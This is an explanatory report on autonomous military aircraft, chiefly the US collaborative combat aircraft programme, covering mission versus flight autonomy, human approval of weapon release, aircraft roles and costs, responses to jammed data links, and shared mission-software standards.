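# Surveillance, Resupply, Swarm and Escort Roles for Autonomous Military Aircraft

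## From remotely piloted drones to aircraft that carry out orders

An autonomous military aircraft has no crew aboard. A person gives it an order, such as "search this area", and its software works out the headings, speeds and camera angles needed to carry it out. Crews on the ground still fly the best-known uncrewed aircraft by radio, but the United States, Australia, China and several other countries are now developing jets that fly themselves. Air forces want some uncrewed aircraft for surveillance, some for carrying supplies or fuel, some for attacking in coordinated groups and some for escorting crewed fighters.

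Much of the public record comes from one US Air Force programme, collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which is developing uncrewed, semi-autonomous combat jets that will work with crewed fighters.

### Steering by radio and giving orders

The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft that entered US service in 2007 for surveillance and strikes, is an example of the older, remotely piloted drones. It has a basic crew of two, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020). A pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member operates the sensors and weapons. A team near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio connection, then hands control to a crew in the United States, who fly the rest of the mission by satellite. A radio connection that carries orders to an aircraft and sends its reports back is called a data link.

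The Reaper depends heavily on its link to a crew on the ground. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022) puts the reach of direct radio at about 50 miles, beyond which the crew needs a satellite. Pilots in a cockpit also use radio to coordinate, but they can keep flying if it fails, while a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link has no pilot. Engineers can program some drones to fly home by GPS when an enemy jams the control signal, which saves the aircraft but abandons the mission. Each additional Reaper in the air also needs another crew on the ground.

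The CCA programme replaces the remote pilot with orders and supervision throughout the flight. The U.S. Air Force slide briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* contrasts direct control of the Reaper with "intent-based commands and monitoring" for the new aircraft. Maintenance staff launch the aircraft, air traffic controllers and the onboard software manage it near the airfield, and command centres track it. During the mission, people aboard several kinds of platform can give it tactical orders.

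Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, one of the two CCA designs now in production, has worked this way since its first flight in October 2025. According to the company, quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *New American fighter drone begins flight testing*, the jet followed a mission plan, adjusted its own controls and throttle, and returned to land at the push of a button while a person supervised. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in an Air Force test a year later, an F-22 pilot gave a Fury high-level directives, which its software interpreted and carried out in real time. The report relies on the Air Force's own announcement, and the combat tasks were simulated.

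### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Flight autonomy software keeps an aircraft stable, on course and clear of obstacles, while mission autonomy software turns an order into a sequence of actions. If the order is to search a valley, the mission software divides the valley into strips, picks a height that suits the camera and sequences the turns. The flight software receives much narrower commands, perhaps a heading and an altitude, and moves the control surfaces and throttle to hold them.

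Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter acquisition for the Air Force, distinguished flight autonomy from mission autonomy at a 2026 symposium (Cantwell, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). Flight autonomy is tightly bound to the airframe, and a fault in it can cause a crash. Mission autonomy directs the aircraft as a weapon system, and engineers can rewrite or replace it without changing the flight controls. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) had made much the same distinction between "core" functions, which an aircraft needs to fly without direct human control, and "mission" functions.

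The U.S. Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the airframe, from a pool of six companies. It requires all six to follow a common government-owned design so that one company's software can run on another's jet. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

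The separation also lets test crews intervene. In 2023 the Air Force was testing the experimental XQ-58A Valkyrie drone at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Lipton (2023) reported in *A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat* that a test pilot flying alongside, or a manager in the control tower, could switch off the AI and leave the basic autopilot running. On one flight the Valkyrie began to roll over and over, and the pilot beside it, Major Ross Elder, at first thought something had gone wrong. The software had calculated that rolling would give its infrared sensors a clearer picture, and the team later concluded that the rolls had served the mission better. The drone was flying soundly, but its choice of manoeuvre surprised the pilot, and a wingman who cannot predict such choices has a problem even when they are good.

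"Autonomy" can also mean something quite modest. The Valkyrie's early software largely followed scripts that the Air Force had refined in millions of simulated runs. According to Cantwell, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, compared training mission autonomy to training a student pilot, because both have to be able to hold position and avoid traffic before moving on to tactics.

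### Who decides to fire

An aircraft that can fly itself for hours may still need a person's approval to release a weapon. Military writers use three phrases to describe a person's role in an attack. With a human "in the loop," a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop," the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop," the system attacks without human involvement once someone has activated it.

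The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that the Pentagon categorizes weapon autonomy mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less by how advanced the technology is. A simple weapon can therefore be "out of the loop" while a very sophisticated jet is "in the loop." The primer equates "in the loop" with the US policy term "semi-autonomous weapon," which means one that engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies because a person picked the target, even though the missile then steers itself.

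Terms such as "on the loop" are also used to describe flying, which causes confusion. When Anduril said its operator was "on the loop", it meant that a person was supervising taxiing and flight. It was not describing who would approve a missile launch.

A hypothetical sortie shows the difference between flying an aircraft remotely and giving it orders. A crewed fighter and an uncrewed jet are looking for a mobile missile launcher. Before take-off, planners give the jet a route, a boundary it must not cross, a fuel reserve and a rule that only the fighter pilot can approve an attack. The jet takes off, climbs, steers around a thunderstorm without needing anyone's approval, and joins the fighter.

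The pilot orders a search of the valley ahead. The jet's mission software picks the search pattern, and after ten minutes it matches a vehicle to its stored descriptions of a launcher. The jet can circle for a better look without the pilot's permission. It sends the pictures to the pilot, who sees what may be a civilian lorry parked alongside and refuses the attack. The jet resumes the search, and the software finds a second vehicle standing alone further up the valley. The pilot approves an attack on it. The jet plans its own approach, releases the missile and turns away.

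Then jamming cuts the data link. The jet completes its last search strip, because the planners allowed for that, and flies home by itself. It passes another likely launcher on the way but cannot fire, since no approval can reach it. The aircraft was highly autonomous in navigation throughout the flight but had no autonomy in the decision to fire.

The same aircraft would have had a human on the loop if the planners had let it attack unless the pilot objected within thirty seconds, and a human out of the loop if they had removed the chance to object. The military case for loosening control is strongest when the communications link is lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations under degraded or blocked communications as the expected use of autonomous weapons, and notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

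Officers in charge of CCA have promised stricter human control. Major General R. Scott Jobe, who set the programme's requirements until 2023, told reporters that a human would always decide when and how such an aircraft engages an enemy. But when Lipton asked whether Air Force drones might eventually strike without sign-off on each attack, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the question was too hypothetical to answer. Requiring human approval for every attack is a choice people have made, and they could change it.

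### From the Third Offset to CCA

The idea of pairing drones with crewed fighters took shape under the Third Offset, a strategy that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, named in 2014. It aimed to use superior technology to offset Russia's and China's ability to mass forces. It was "third" because the United States had earlier relied on nuclear weapons, and then on stealth and precision weapons, for the same purpose. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the "loyal wingman" to this period. A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that supports and protects a crewed one, whose pilot directs it.

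Early experiments used existing fighters. In 2017 Lockheed Martin used an F-16 as a stand-in for a drone to test autonomous flight during simulated attacks on ground targets. The Pentagon stopped using the Third Offset label around 2018, when a new administration wrote its own defence strategy, but work on the wingman continued.

The next step was Skyborg, which the Air Force made one of its three priority research programmes in 2019. Skyborg was software that many kinds of aircraft could carry, and Air & Space Forces Magazine linked it to a plan for "attritable" aircraft. An attritable aircraft is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it, but it is built for repeated use, unlike a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes its target.

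*Skyborg*, Davis's article for the Air Force's own magazine, listed the jobs the service's planners had in mind. Uncrewed wingmen could fly ahead to extend a pilot's view, fire at targets the pilot had designated, or absorb missiles otherwise aimed at the crewed aircraft. Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, was enthusiastic about these uses but called the AI of the day fragile and said an adversary could confuse it very easily.

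Skyborg software flew on two types of drone in 2021. It responded to navigation commands, coordinated the drones' manoeuvres, and kept them within their assigned airspace and performance limits. Most of these are basic flying skills, far less advanced than combat tactics, but Helfrich credits this early work with speeding up what followed.

CCA grew out of the Air Force's plan for its next crewed fighter. By 2022, as Brown recounts, that plan had become a "family of systems" with much cheaper uncrewed aircraft alongside the fighter. Five companies won initial contracts in 2024, and the Air Force soon narrowed the field to Anduril and General Atomics. Both prototypes flew in 2025, and both companies received production contracts in June 2026. Anduril's Fury fired its first missile that July. General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance followed in November with a launch at a digital target, according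 to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). These tests show that the jets can carry and release a missile, but they are much weaker evidence of how the mission software would cope with an opponent trying to deceive it.

### Numbers, cost and pilots

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the official case for these aircraft is that they would expand the fighter fleet, protect human pilots, and cost less than current fighters.

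The number of aircraft comes first because the US fleet has been shrinking since the 1990s, partly due to the cost of aircraft, while China has built up long-range missiles and air defences. More aircraft give a defender more to track and shoot at. Jobe called this "mass" and stressed that it might need fewer people.

The argument about numbers depends on cost. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect savings after purchase, because much of the training could happen in simulators and the jets would fly less. But Hoehn and colleagues found that uncrewed aircraft appeared more prone to the most serious class of accident, so an air force would probably have to buy more of them to keep the same number available. That record comes from an earlier generation of mostly remotely piloted aircraft, and it is not yet clear whether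 the new jets will do better.

Sparing pilots is the easiest of the three to understand. Attacks on air defences are among the most dangerous missions in an air campaign, and a commander can send an uncrewed jet where the risk to a crew would be unacceptable. The absence of a crew may also matter politically. After Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone in 2019, the Trump administration reportedly considered retaliatory strikes but held back. One case is not enough to show that the absence of a crew was the reason, but some analysts argue that states treat losing a drone as less serious than losing a crew.

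The motives also conflict. Better sensors and defences help an aircraft survive but raise its price, so militaries can buy fewer aircraft and are more reluctant to lose them.

### The four roles

The four roles for these aircraft match those in Lipton's New York Times article of August 2023. Lipton wrote that the Air Force would have a range of specialised types: "Some will focus on surveillance or resupply missions, others will fly in attack swarms", and others would serve as a "loyal wingman" to a human pilot.

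Surveillance drones watch an area or look for particular targets and send back what their sensors pick up. Resupply drones carry cargo to forces that are hard or dangerous to reach, and related aircraft refuel other planes. An attack swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share information and divide an attack among themselves; many drones launched together without that coordination are a mass raid rather than a swarm. Escort drones, also called loyal wingmen, fly with a crewed aircraft and scout, shoot or draw fire as its pilot directs.

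The list of four roles is a journalist's summary, and it does not match the Air Force's account of CCA. The Congressional Research Service lists the programme's missions as fighting other aircraft, attacking ground targets, jamming and other electronic warfare, finding targets for others to hit, and gathering intelligence. These do not include resupply, or swarming as a separate mission. Cargo drones have a separate history. The Marine Corps was flying supplies to remote outposts in Afghanistan with an uncrewed helicopter, the K-MAX, years before CCA existed. The four roles are a fair guide to what militaries want from uncrewed aircraft in general, but no single programme is buying aircraft for all of them.

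## How missions are divided among aircraft types

A single uncrewed aircraft built to scout, deliver fuel, attack and escort a fighter would do most of those jobs badly, because speed, endurance, payload, stealth and a low price require conflicting design choices. Air forces therefore buy several types, and these trade-offs explain the types better than the categories of surveillance, resupply, swarm and escort do.

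### Why one design cannot do every job

Engineers estimate how far a jet can cruise with the Breguet range equation:

range = (speed ÷ fuel consumption) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

Fuel consumption here is the weight of fuel the engine burns each hour for each unit of thrust, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term depends on how much of the take-off weight is fuel. If fuel makes up 40 per cent of a jet's take-off weight and the jet burns all of it, the last term is ln(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.51. If the designer replaces a quarter of that fuel with a bigger radar, the term drops to ln(1 ÷ 0.7), about 0.36, and the jet loses roughly 30 per cent of its range. A larger aircraft could carry both the fuel and the radar, but it would cost more.

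An aircraft's ratio of lift to drag depends mostly on its shape. Long, narrow wings give a lot of lift for little drag, which is why the Reaper looks like a powered glider, but they are a poor choice for an aircraft that has to turn hard or fly close to the speed of sound. Propellers use less fuel than jets at low speed but lose that advantage as the aircraft gets faster. An escort has to keep pace with fighters, so it needs a jet engine and shorter wings, which reduce its endurance.

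Missiles under the wings reflect radar energy, so a stealth aircraft carries them in an internal bay, which takes up room that could otherwise hold fuel or cargo.

The Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), the US Air Force's planned low-cost successor to the Reaper, shows that designers can give up speed for some missions. The July 2026 request to industry specified a payload of 2,800 pounds, a speed of 200 knots and a radius, the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return, of 2,300 nautical miles (Jamison, 2026, *DIU Issues Solicitation for Massed Modular Aircraft*). At 200 knots the MMA would need eleven and a half hours to fly that far. That speed is enough for watching a coastline all day, but not for escorting a fighter that cruises more than twice as fast. The MMA will probably have turboprop engines to hold down its cost, according to The Vanguard USA, which summarises reporting by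 Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Price matters most when aircraft are likely to be shot down. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* reports that the Air Force has lost at least 45 Reapers in the Middle East, including in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and has 135 left. It gives the manufacturer's price for a basic Reaper as about $16 million. With its sensors and other mission equipment, a Reaper can cost up to $50 million. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that a newer version, the MQ-9B, might replace some of the losses but worried about the cost of losing one. A slow aircraft over defended territory has to be either hard to detect or cheap enough to lose, and the Air Force has mostly chosen low cost for MMA.

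### Sorting by mission and by acceptable loss

Colonel Kevin Anderson, a US Air Force officer at NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, sorts these aircraft into five mission categories in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2025): combat, reconnaissance, bomber, mobility and training. Reconnaissance matches the surveillance role, mobility covers resupply and refuelling, and combat aircraft are the escorts. This report's four roles don't include a separate one for bombers or trainers.

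Anderson's list has no swarm category. Swarming is a way of operating that many types of aircraft could adopt. The Royal Air Force's 2024 *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* allows a swarm to mix types, so an air force could form one from reconnaissance aircraft, combat aircraft or both. "Attack swarm" therefore differs from the other three roles because it describes tactics, with little indication of what the aircraft looks like.

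Anderson also describes how the categories would work together. A reconnaissance aircraft flies into defended airspace, finds a target and alerts the pilot of a crewed fighter. The pilot sends a new task to a nearby combat drone, which attacks. Each aircraft can be designed for its own part of the job, but all three depend on data links that an enemy will try to jam.

Reconnaissance alone includes missions that need very different aircraft. Anderson wants some aircraft to patrol NATO's eastern flank, the Arctic and the Red Sea for long periods, and others to make risky flights inside an enemy's air defences. One airframe is unlikely to do both well, because long patrols favour long wings and low fuel consumption, while flights inside air defences favour stealth or a very low price.

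The Royal Air Force's strategy instead sorts aircraft into three tiers by how much losing one would matter. Tier 1 aircraft are disposable and fly one mission or very few. Tier 2 aircraft are attritable, meaning commanders expect them to return but can accept losses. Tier 3 aircraft are survivable, and losing one would significantly affect how the force fights. The strategy calls "loyal wingman" an outdated term because tiers 2 and 3 now cover such aircraft.

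As well as sorting its aircraft into tiers, the Royal Air Force maps them onto four kinds of mission: control of the air, attack, intelligence and surveillance, and mobility. Its analysts found that small disposable aircraft could often switch between the first three with a change of equipment. They expected larger, multi-role Tier 2 aircraft to become common across the force, although some critical tasks would still need specialised aircraft. JAPCC, where Anderson works, has since moved in the same direction. Its *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) defines these aircraft by their autonomy and modularity rather than by their airframe.

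Interchangeable equipment, however, works best between missions that need similar speed and range, such as scouting and jamming beside a fighter. A ground crew can replace the camera in an aircraft's nose with a jammer, but it cannot swap the wings or turn a fighter-sized jet into a tanker.

### What the United States is buying

The table lists the main US programmes that bear on the four roles. The two prices leave out sensors, weapons and other mission equipment.

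| Programme | Role | Range | Price target | Planned number | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A Vengeance (General Atomics) and FQ-44A Fury (Anduril) | Air combat beside crewed fighters | More than 700 nautical miles | About $20 million | More than 150 by the end of the decade; 500 by 2032 | Production contracts awarded June 2026 |
| Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA) | Surveillance and strike | 2,300-nautical-mile radius requested | About $10 million | 100 by 2029; 500 by 2032 | Development contracts under way; winners not public |
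| Family of Affordable Mass Missiles | Low-cost cruise missiles for one-way strikes | – | – | Tens of thousands of low-cost munitions of all types | Three designs in testing |
| MQ-25A Stingray (Boeing, for the US Navy) | Refuelling other aircraft | Fuel delivery about 500 nautical miles from the carrier | – | 76 | Navy working to field it |

The ranges are only roughly comparable. European Security & Defence gives an operating range for the two CCAs, while the MMA request specified a radius. The Vanguard USA also reports that the MMA should fly about 4,000 miles, less than the 4,600-nautical-mile round trip that the requested radius implies.

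The CCA price is a target, and the first aircraft may cost more. The Air Force has not said what the June contracts are worth. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) reports that analysts at Defence Insight put them at $4.5 billion for 150 aircraft, or about $30 million each, but the analysts used an older official cost target. AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* reports that Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, has said an MMA should cost about half as much as a CCA and a tenth as much as a fifth-generation fighter. That makes a CCA about a fifth the price of such a fighter, down from the earlier official estimate of a third. The newer comparison covers the air vehicle alone, which may explain some of the difference.

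The long-term goal of about 1,000 CCAs began with Frank Kendall, Meink's predecessor, who assumed two for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service. Production would have to rise steeply to meet the nearer target of 500 by 2032. If the Air Force has only a little over 150 at the end of the decade, it must add nearly 350 in about two years. Anduril says it aims to build 150 a year, so the two companies together might meet the target if Congress funds the purchases.

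For fiscal 2027 the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying CCAs, another $150 million for advance purchases and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Congress has not yet approved the request. A temporary funding law keeps the government running largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*. Meink complained that temporary funding discourages companies from investing in the factories they would need.

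The MMA schedule is even more ambitious. In July 2026 the Air Force planned to have its first 20 ready for operations in fiscal 2031. In September, Defense Daily's *Meink Directs MMA Acceleration, USAF Eyes $10 Million Unit Cost* reported that Meink might move this up by two years, and later that month he set a goal of 100 aircraft by 2029. In October he said that working prototypes would arrive by 2028 and large-scale production start in 2029. To meet the goal, factories would have to deliver most of the 100 aircraft almost as soon as production began. The Vanguard USA names seven companies that were reportedly still competing in late September, but the Air Force has not confirmed the list or said who won contracts. Meink acknowledged that the plan was "heavily dependent" on money from Congress.

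### Where the purchases depart from the four roles

MMA combines surveillance and strike, as the Reaper does. Meink has called it "the autonomous bomber", and MeriTalk also lists electronic warfare and relaying communications among MMA's possible missions. Wilsbach told Congress in May 2026 that Reapers had carried out far more strikes than any other aircraft in the US operation against Iran. Combining the two roles makes sense because an aircraft that finds a vehicle after a six-hour search is already in position to strike it. The vehicle might leave before a second aircraft could arrive.

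The first CCAs are meant for air-to-air combat, a narrower job than the escort role suggests. An Air Force general told Congress in 2023 that the service also wanted CCAs as sensor carriers and jammers, but would begin with aircraft that add to a fighter's firepower. Wilsbach said in September 2026 that "Inc 1 is air-to-air," referring to Increment 1, the first batch, which is made up of the Vengeance and the Fury. The "F" in their designations stands for fighter. At first, a pilot who needs a radar jammed or a ground target hit will have to rely mainly on other aircraft.

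The table includes no dedicated attack swarm. The closest programme buys cruise missiles. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Signs Deals With 3 Firms to Advance Cruise Missile Development*, describes agreements with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5 to test three low-cost designs. Some versions have lugs for hanging from an aircraft, and others come on pallets. A large launch would count as a swarm only if the missiles coordinated with one another. The missiles' classification is also unsettled, since the Royal Air Force's strategy does not count cruise missiles as uncrewed systems.

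Meink also wants special operations forces to have thousands of autonomous one-way attack weapons by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The article reports that he expects "tens of thousands" of MMAs by 2030, but that figure almost certainly refers to munitions. The same article gives a goal of 100 MMAs in 2029, and Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* applies the larger number to low-cost, long-range munitions.

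Neither of the Air Force's main aircraft programmes covers refuelling or cargo. The MQ-25A belongs to the Navy. Boeing recently received a $552 million award for uncrewed refuelling aircraft, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A tanker carries a heavy load over a long distance and has little need to turn like a fighter, so a separate design makes sense.

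### The second batch of CCAs

The Air Force has not decided what its next CCA, Increment 2, should do. Many observers expected a cheaper aircraft that would add ground attack and surveillance, but in September 2025 Colonel Helfrich said the service had not made that choice. A year later Wilsbach was still asking whether it should attack ground targets, carry more sensors, have a longer or shorter range, or cost much less. It might also launch from another aircraft instead of a runway. Wilsbach said it was too early to settle these questions because crews had not yet learned from the first batch.

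Choices about an aircraft's launch method, size and cost depend on each other. An aircraft released in flight from a larger one does not need landing gear strong enough for take-off or enough fuel to reach the battle alone, so it can be small and cheap. However, somebody has to fly the larger aircraft close enough to the battle to release it.

*More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the Air Force initially picked nine firms and that more than 20 remained eligible in June 2026. *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the concept phase could finish by May 2027, with up to six designs going forward. Air Force officials have also raised the possibility of two related aircraft, one for the United States and one for an ally. Several designs would let the service divide missions among them,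 but it would also have more types to maintain.

### Flying aircraft and mock-ups elsewhere

Britain's Royal Air Force brought StormShroud, a small autonomous aircraft, into service in May 2025 to jam enemy radars in support of F-35B and Typhoon pilots. The initial order was for 24.

Storm Fighter, Britain's planned equivalent of CCA, is much further away. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, announced the name in 2026 and said the aircraft would protect crewed fighters and attack alongside them. The government has set aside £300 million to start work and hopes to fly a demonstrator around 2030, according to Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"*. Britain is also planning Storm Chrome for electronic warfare and Storm Fire for long-range strikes. These three aircraft divide the work by mission, whereas in its 2024 strategy Britain envisaged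 multi-role aircraft spreading across the force.

Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing builds, made its hundredth flight in March 2025. European Security & Defence reports that two or more Ghost Bats flew missions together that year, shared sensor data and practised protecting a crewed radar aircraft. Boeing puts the Ghost Bat's range at about 2,000 nautical miles. Crews can swap the sensors in its nose, but the first two versions have no internal weapons bay, and a later version may need larger wings to carry one. In December 2025 Australia ordered six operational aircraft.

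Turkey's Kizilelma is also flying. Its manufacturer, Baykar, lists its payload as 1,500 kilograms. Turkey intends it to fly missions both alone and alongside the country's new crewed fighter.

Anderson lists China among the countries developing such aircraft, but China publishes little about its programmes. In November 2025 its air force released video of the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone, flying beside a J-20 fighter. Two months earlier, China carried several other uncrewed jets on trucks in a military parade in Beijing, which gives little evidence of whether those types can fly.

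Other European projects were mostly models and concepts when European Security & Defence surveyed them in late 2025. Airbus had shown a full-scale model of a 15.5-metre wingman and was still working on the concept. The missile maker MBDA planned a four-metre expendable aircraft that could scout and act as a decoy, with a demonstrator to fly in 2029. The German company Diehl had exhibited a model of a smaller one with a range of about 500 kilometres. Britain, Italy and Japan expect their next crewed fighter to work with drones but had put the fighter first. An executive at Leonardo, the Italian partner, suggested converting one of the company's training jets into a drone. This would use an airframe that already flies, but the drone would keep the shape and weight of an aircraft built around a cockpit.

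### A proposed command for autonomous warfare

Each US military service currently decides for itself which uncrewed aircraft it needs. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build up drones and robotic systems across all the services. A planning effort called Project Agincourt is supposed to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

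Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to discuss the Autonomous Warfare Command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Accounts differ on whether Congress has to approve the command itself. Vincent writes that it requires a law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cites an existing law that lets the president create such a command and then notify Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more specific and has a recent precedent. Even so, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

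That legislation looks uncertain. A Senate committee has proposed a similar robotics command in its defence policy bill, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports weak support for the idea in early December. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was meant to come from a separate spending bill that may not pass. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has said the $350 billion version is "not going to happen", though a smaller one might.

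Supporters argue that one command would get autonomous systems into use faster. Critics interviewed for Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* expect it to duplicate work the services already do and to lobby for a bigger budget. The first effects on the aircraft programmes may come from the small Pentagon office running Project Agincourt, which can already recommend how the services divide their money between autonomous systems. National Law Review expects the services to keep most of the purchasing funds. The Pentagon has not explained how the command would work with existing programmes such as CCA and the MQ-25A.

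## How one person directs several aircraft

A fighter pilot directing an uncrewed jet has to keep track of what it is doing, give it tasks, check that the orders have arrived and assess the information it sends back, all while flying their own aircraft. The number of jets a pilot can handle depends mostly on how long each can work unattended and how much of the pilot's time each takes when it needs attention.

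### From the pilot's screen to the controls and back

A fighter pilot can use a tablet in the cockpit to give orders to a drone. The US Air Force plans to add tablet controls to 142 of its F-22 fighters, at about $86,000 per aircraft, according to NextGen Defense. The tablet connects to a computing module that lets engineers add new software to the F-22 more easily. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a flight in which a pilot used this equipment to send orders to an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone.

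The data link then carries the order to the uncrewed jet. NextGen Defense expects pilots to use the Intra-Flight Data Link, a jam-resistant connection already working on the F-22. The order can be a short message that names a task, an area and a time limit. This uses far less of the link's capacity than steering a drone by hand, which needs a constant stream of commands in one direction and video in the other.

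Mission autonomy software on board the jet turns the order into a plan, which flight autonomy software then flies. The mission software must check the order against the remaining fuel, the boundaries that planners set before take-off and any task already under way. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) reports that the first version of the mission software will mainly use air-to-air weapons and communicate with crewed aircraft by accepting tasks and sending back sensor data.

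The jet's reports travel back along the same path. The first should confirm that the order arrived. Later ones might give the jet's position, remaining fuel and sensor findings. A pilot has little time to watch video, so the mission software has to select which findings to send and which to hold for later. It should send enough to keep the pilot from missing something important, but not so much that the pilot stops reading the reports.

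Firing requires an extra exchange, in which the jet sends the proposed target and waits for an answer. The U.S. Air Force emphasised that a person oversaw the weapon's release in the Fury's July 2026 missile test.

### When the link is jammed

An uncrewed jet that loses contact can continue its task, hold in a safe area while it tries to reconnect, return to base, or abort part of the mission. Planners choose the response before take-off, based on how far the exchange with the operator would have got when contact was lost. The Air Force has said little publicly about its rules for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The table shows how the choice generally works for an aircraft that needs a person's approval for every attack.

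| When the link fails | What the jet has to work with | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new order arrives | The previous order | Continue the previous task |
| After the order arrives but before the pilot receives the acknowledgement | The new order | Carry it out, and keep trying to confirm |
| During a search or patrol | A task with a boundary and a time limit | Continue to the limit, then hold or return |
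| While waiting for approval to attack | A possible target and no approval | Abort the attack, then resume the task or return |
| After approval but before release | An approval the pilot can no longer withdraw | Follow the rule planners set, with abort as the cautious choice |
| While sending a report | Unsent pictures and data | Store them and send them later |

If the acknowledgement does not get through, as in the second row, the pilot cannot tell whether the jet has the new order or is still following the old one. Sending the order again could make the jet do the task twice, unless each order carries a number that lets the software recognise a repeat. The display also has to show which orders are unconfirmed, or the pilot may assume that a jet is guarding one side of the formation when it is still somewhere else.

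An approval to attack can also go out of date. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a vehicle and the link to the aircraft fails ten seconds later. If a bus then pulls up beside the vehicle, the pilot cannot call off the attack. Planners could make the approval expire after a few seconds or require a working link until the weapon is released. Both rules would prevent some legitimate attacks, and the second would let an enemy stop attacks by jamming the link.

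Holding is often a sensible response to a short loss of the link, because links also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a turn that puts the jet's body between its antenna and the fighter. But holding uses fuel. A jet circling at 400 knots for five minutes flies about 33 nautical miles without getting any closer to its target or its base. It may also be within reach of enemy missiles. Holding therefore needs a time limit, and the jet has to leave early if its fuel falls to the amount it needs to get home.

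Flight autonomy does not depend on the link, so it keeps working during jamming. Jamming is harder to handle when it coincides with another failure, such as a damaged engine. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs is working on the part of the Air Force's software design that covers detecting faults, recovering from them and adapting the mission.

### Software that can move between aircraft

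The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the Air Force's common design for mission software. It sets out how the software and the aircraft exchange information, so that products from different makers can work together. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) explains that the airframe's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy and builds the aircraft to the standard. The manufacturer also installs the mission autonomy.

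The Air Force published the standard in July 2026 so that other companies could build to it. The government's main motive is to avoid depending on one supplier. If only Anduril knew how to connect software to the Fury, the Air Force would have to go back to Anduril for every change and pay its price. The second motive is speed, because updates to the mission software do not affect the aircraft's airworthiness, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

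Test flights have partly shown that the separation works. In February 2026 Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, first flew its Sidekick software on General Atomics' jet. Twelve days later Shield AI, an autonomy software company, flew its Hivemind software on Anduril's jet. During the first Sidekick mission, the General Atomics jet followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). Each company's software has since flown on both jets.

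In a more demanding test, a Fury switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice software during a single flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* also describes a flight by Northrop Grumman's Model 437 in which Hivemind flew a patrol and manoeuvred to engage a target before handing control back to Northrop's software. According to the same page, companies will be able to move software between aircraft in hours instead of months.

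These flights show that the connections work, but not that a program performs equally well on every aircraft. Mission software has to plan around a jet's fuel use, turning ability and sensors. If its figures for any of these are wrong, it could send valid commands and still leave the jet short of fuel or out of position. Each combination of software and aircraft therefore needs its own testing.

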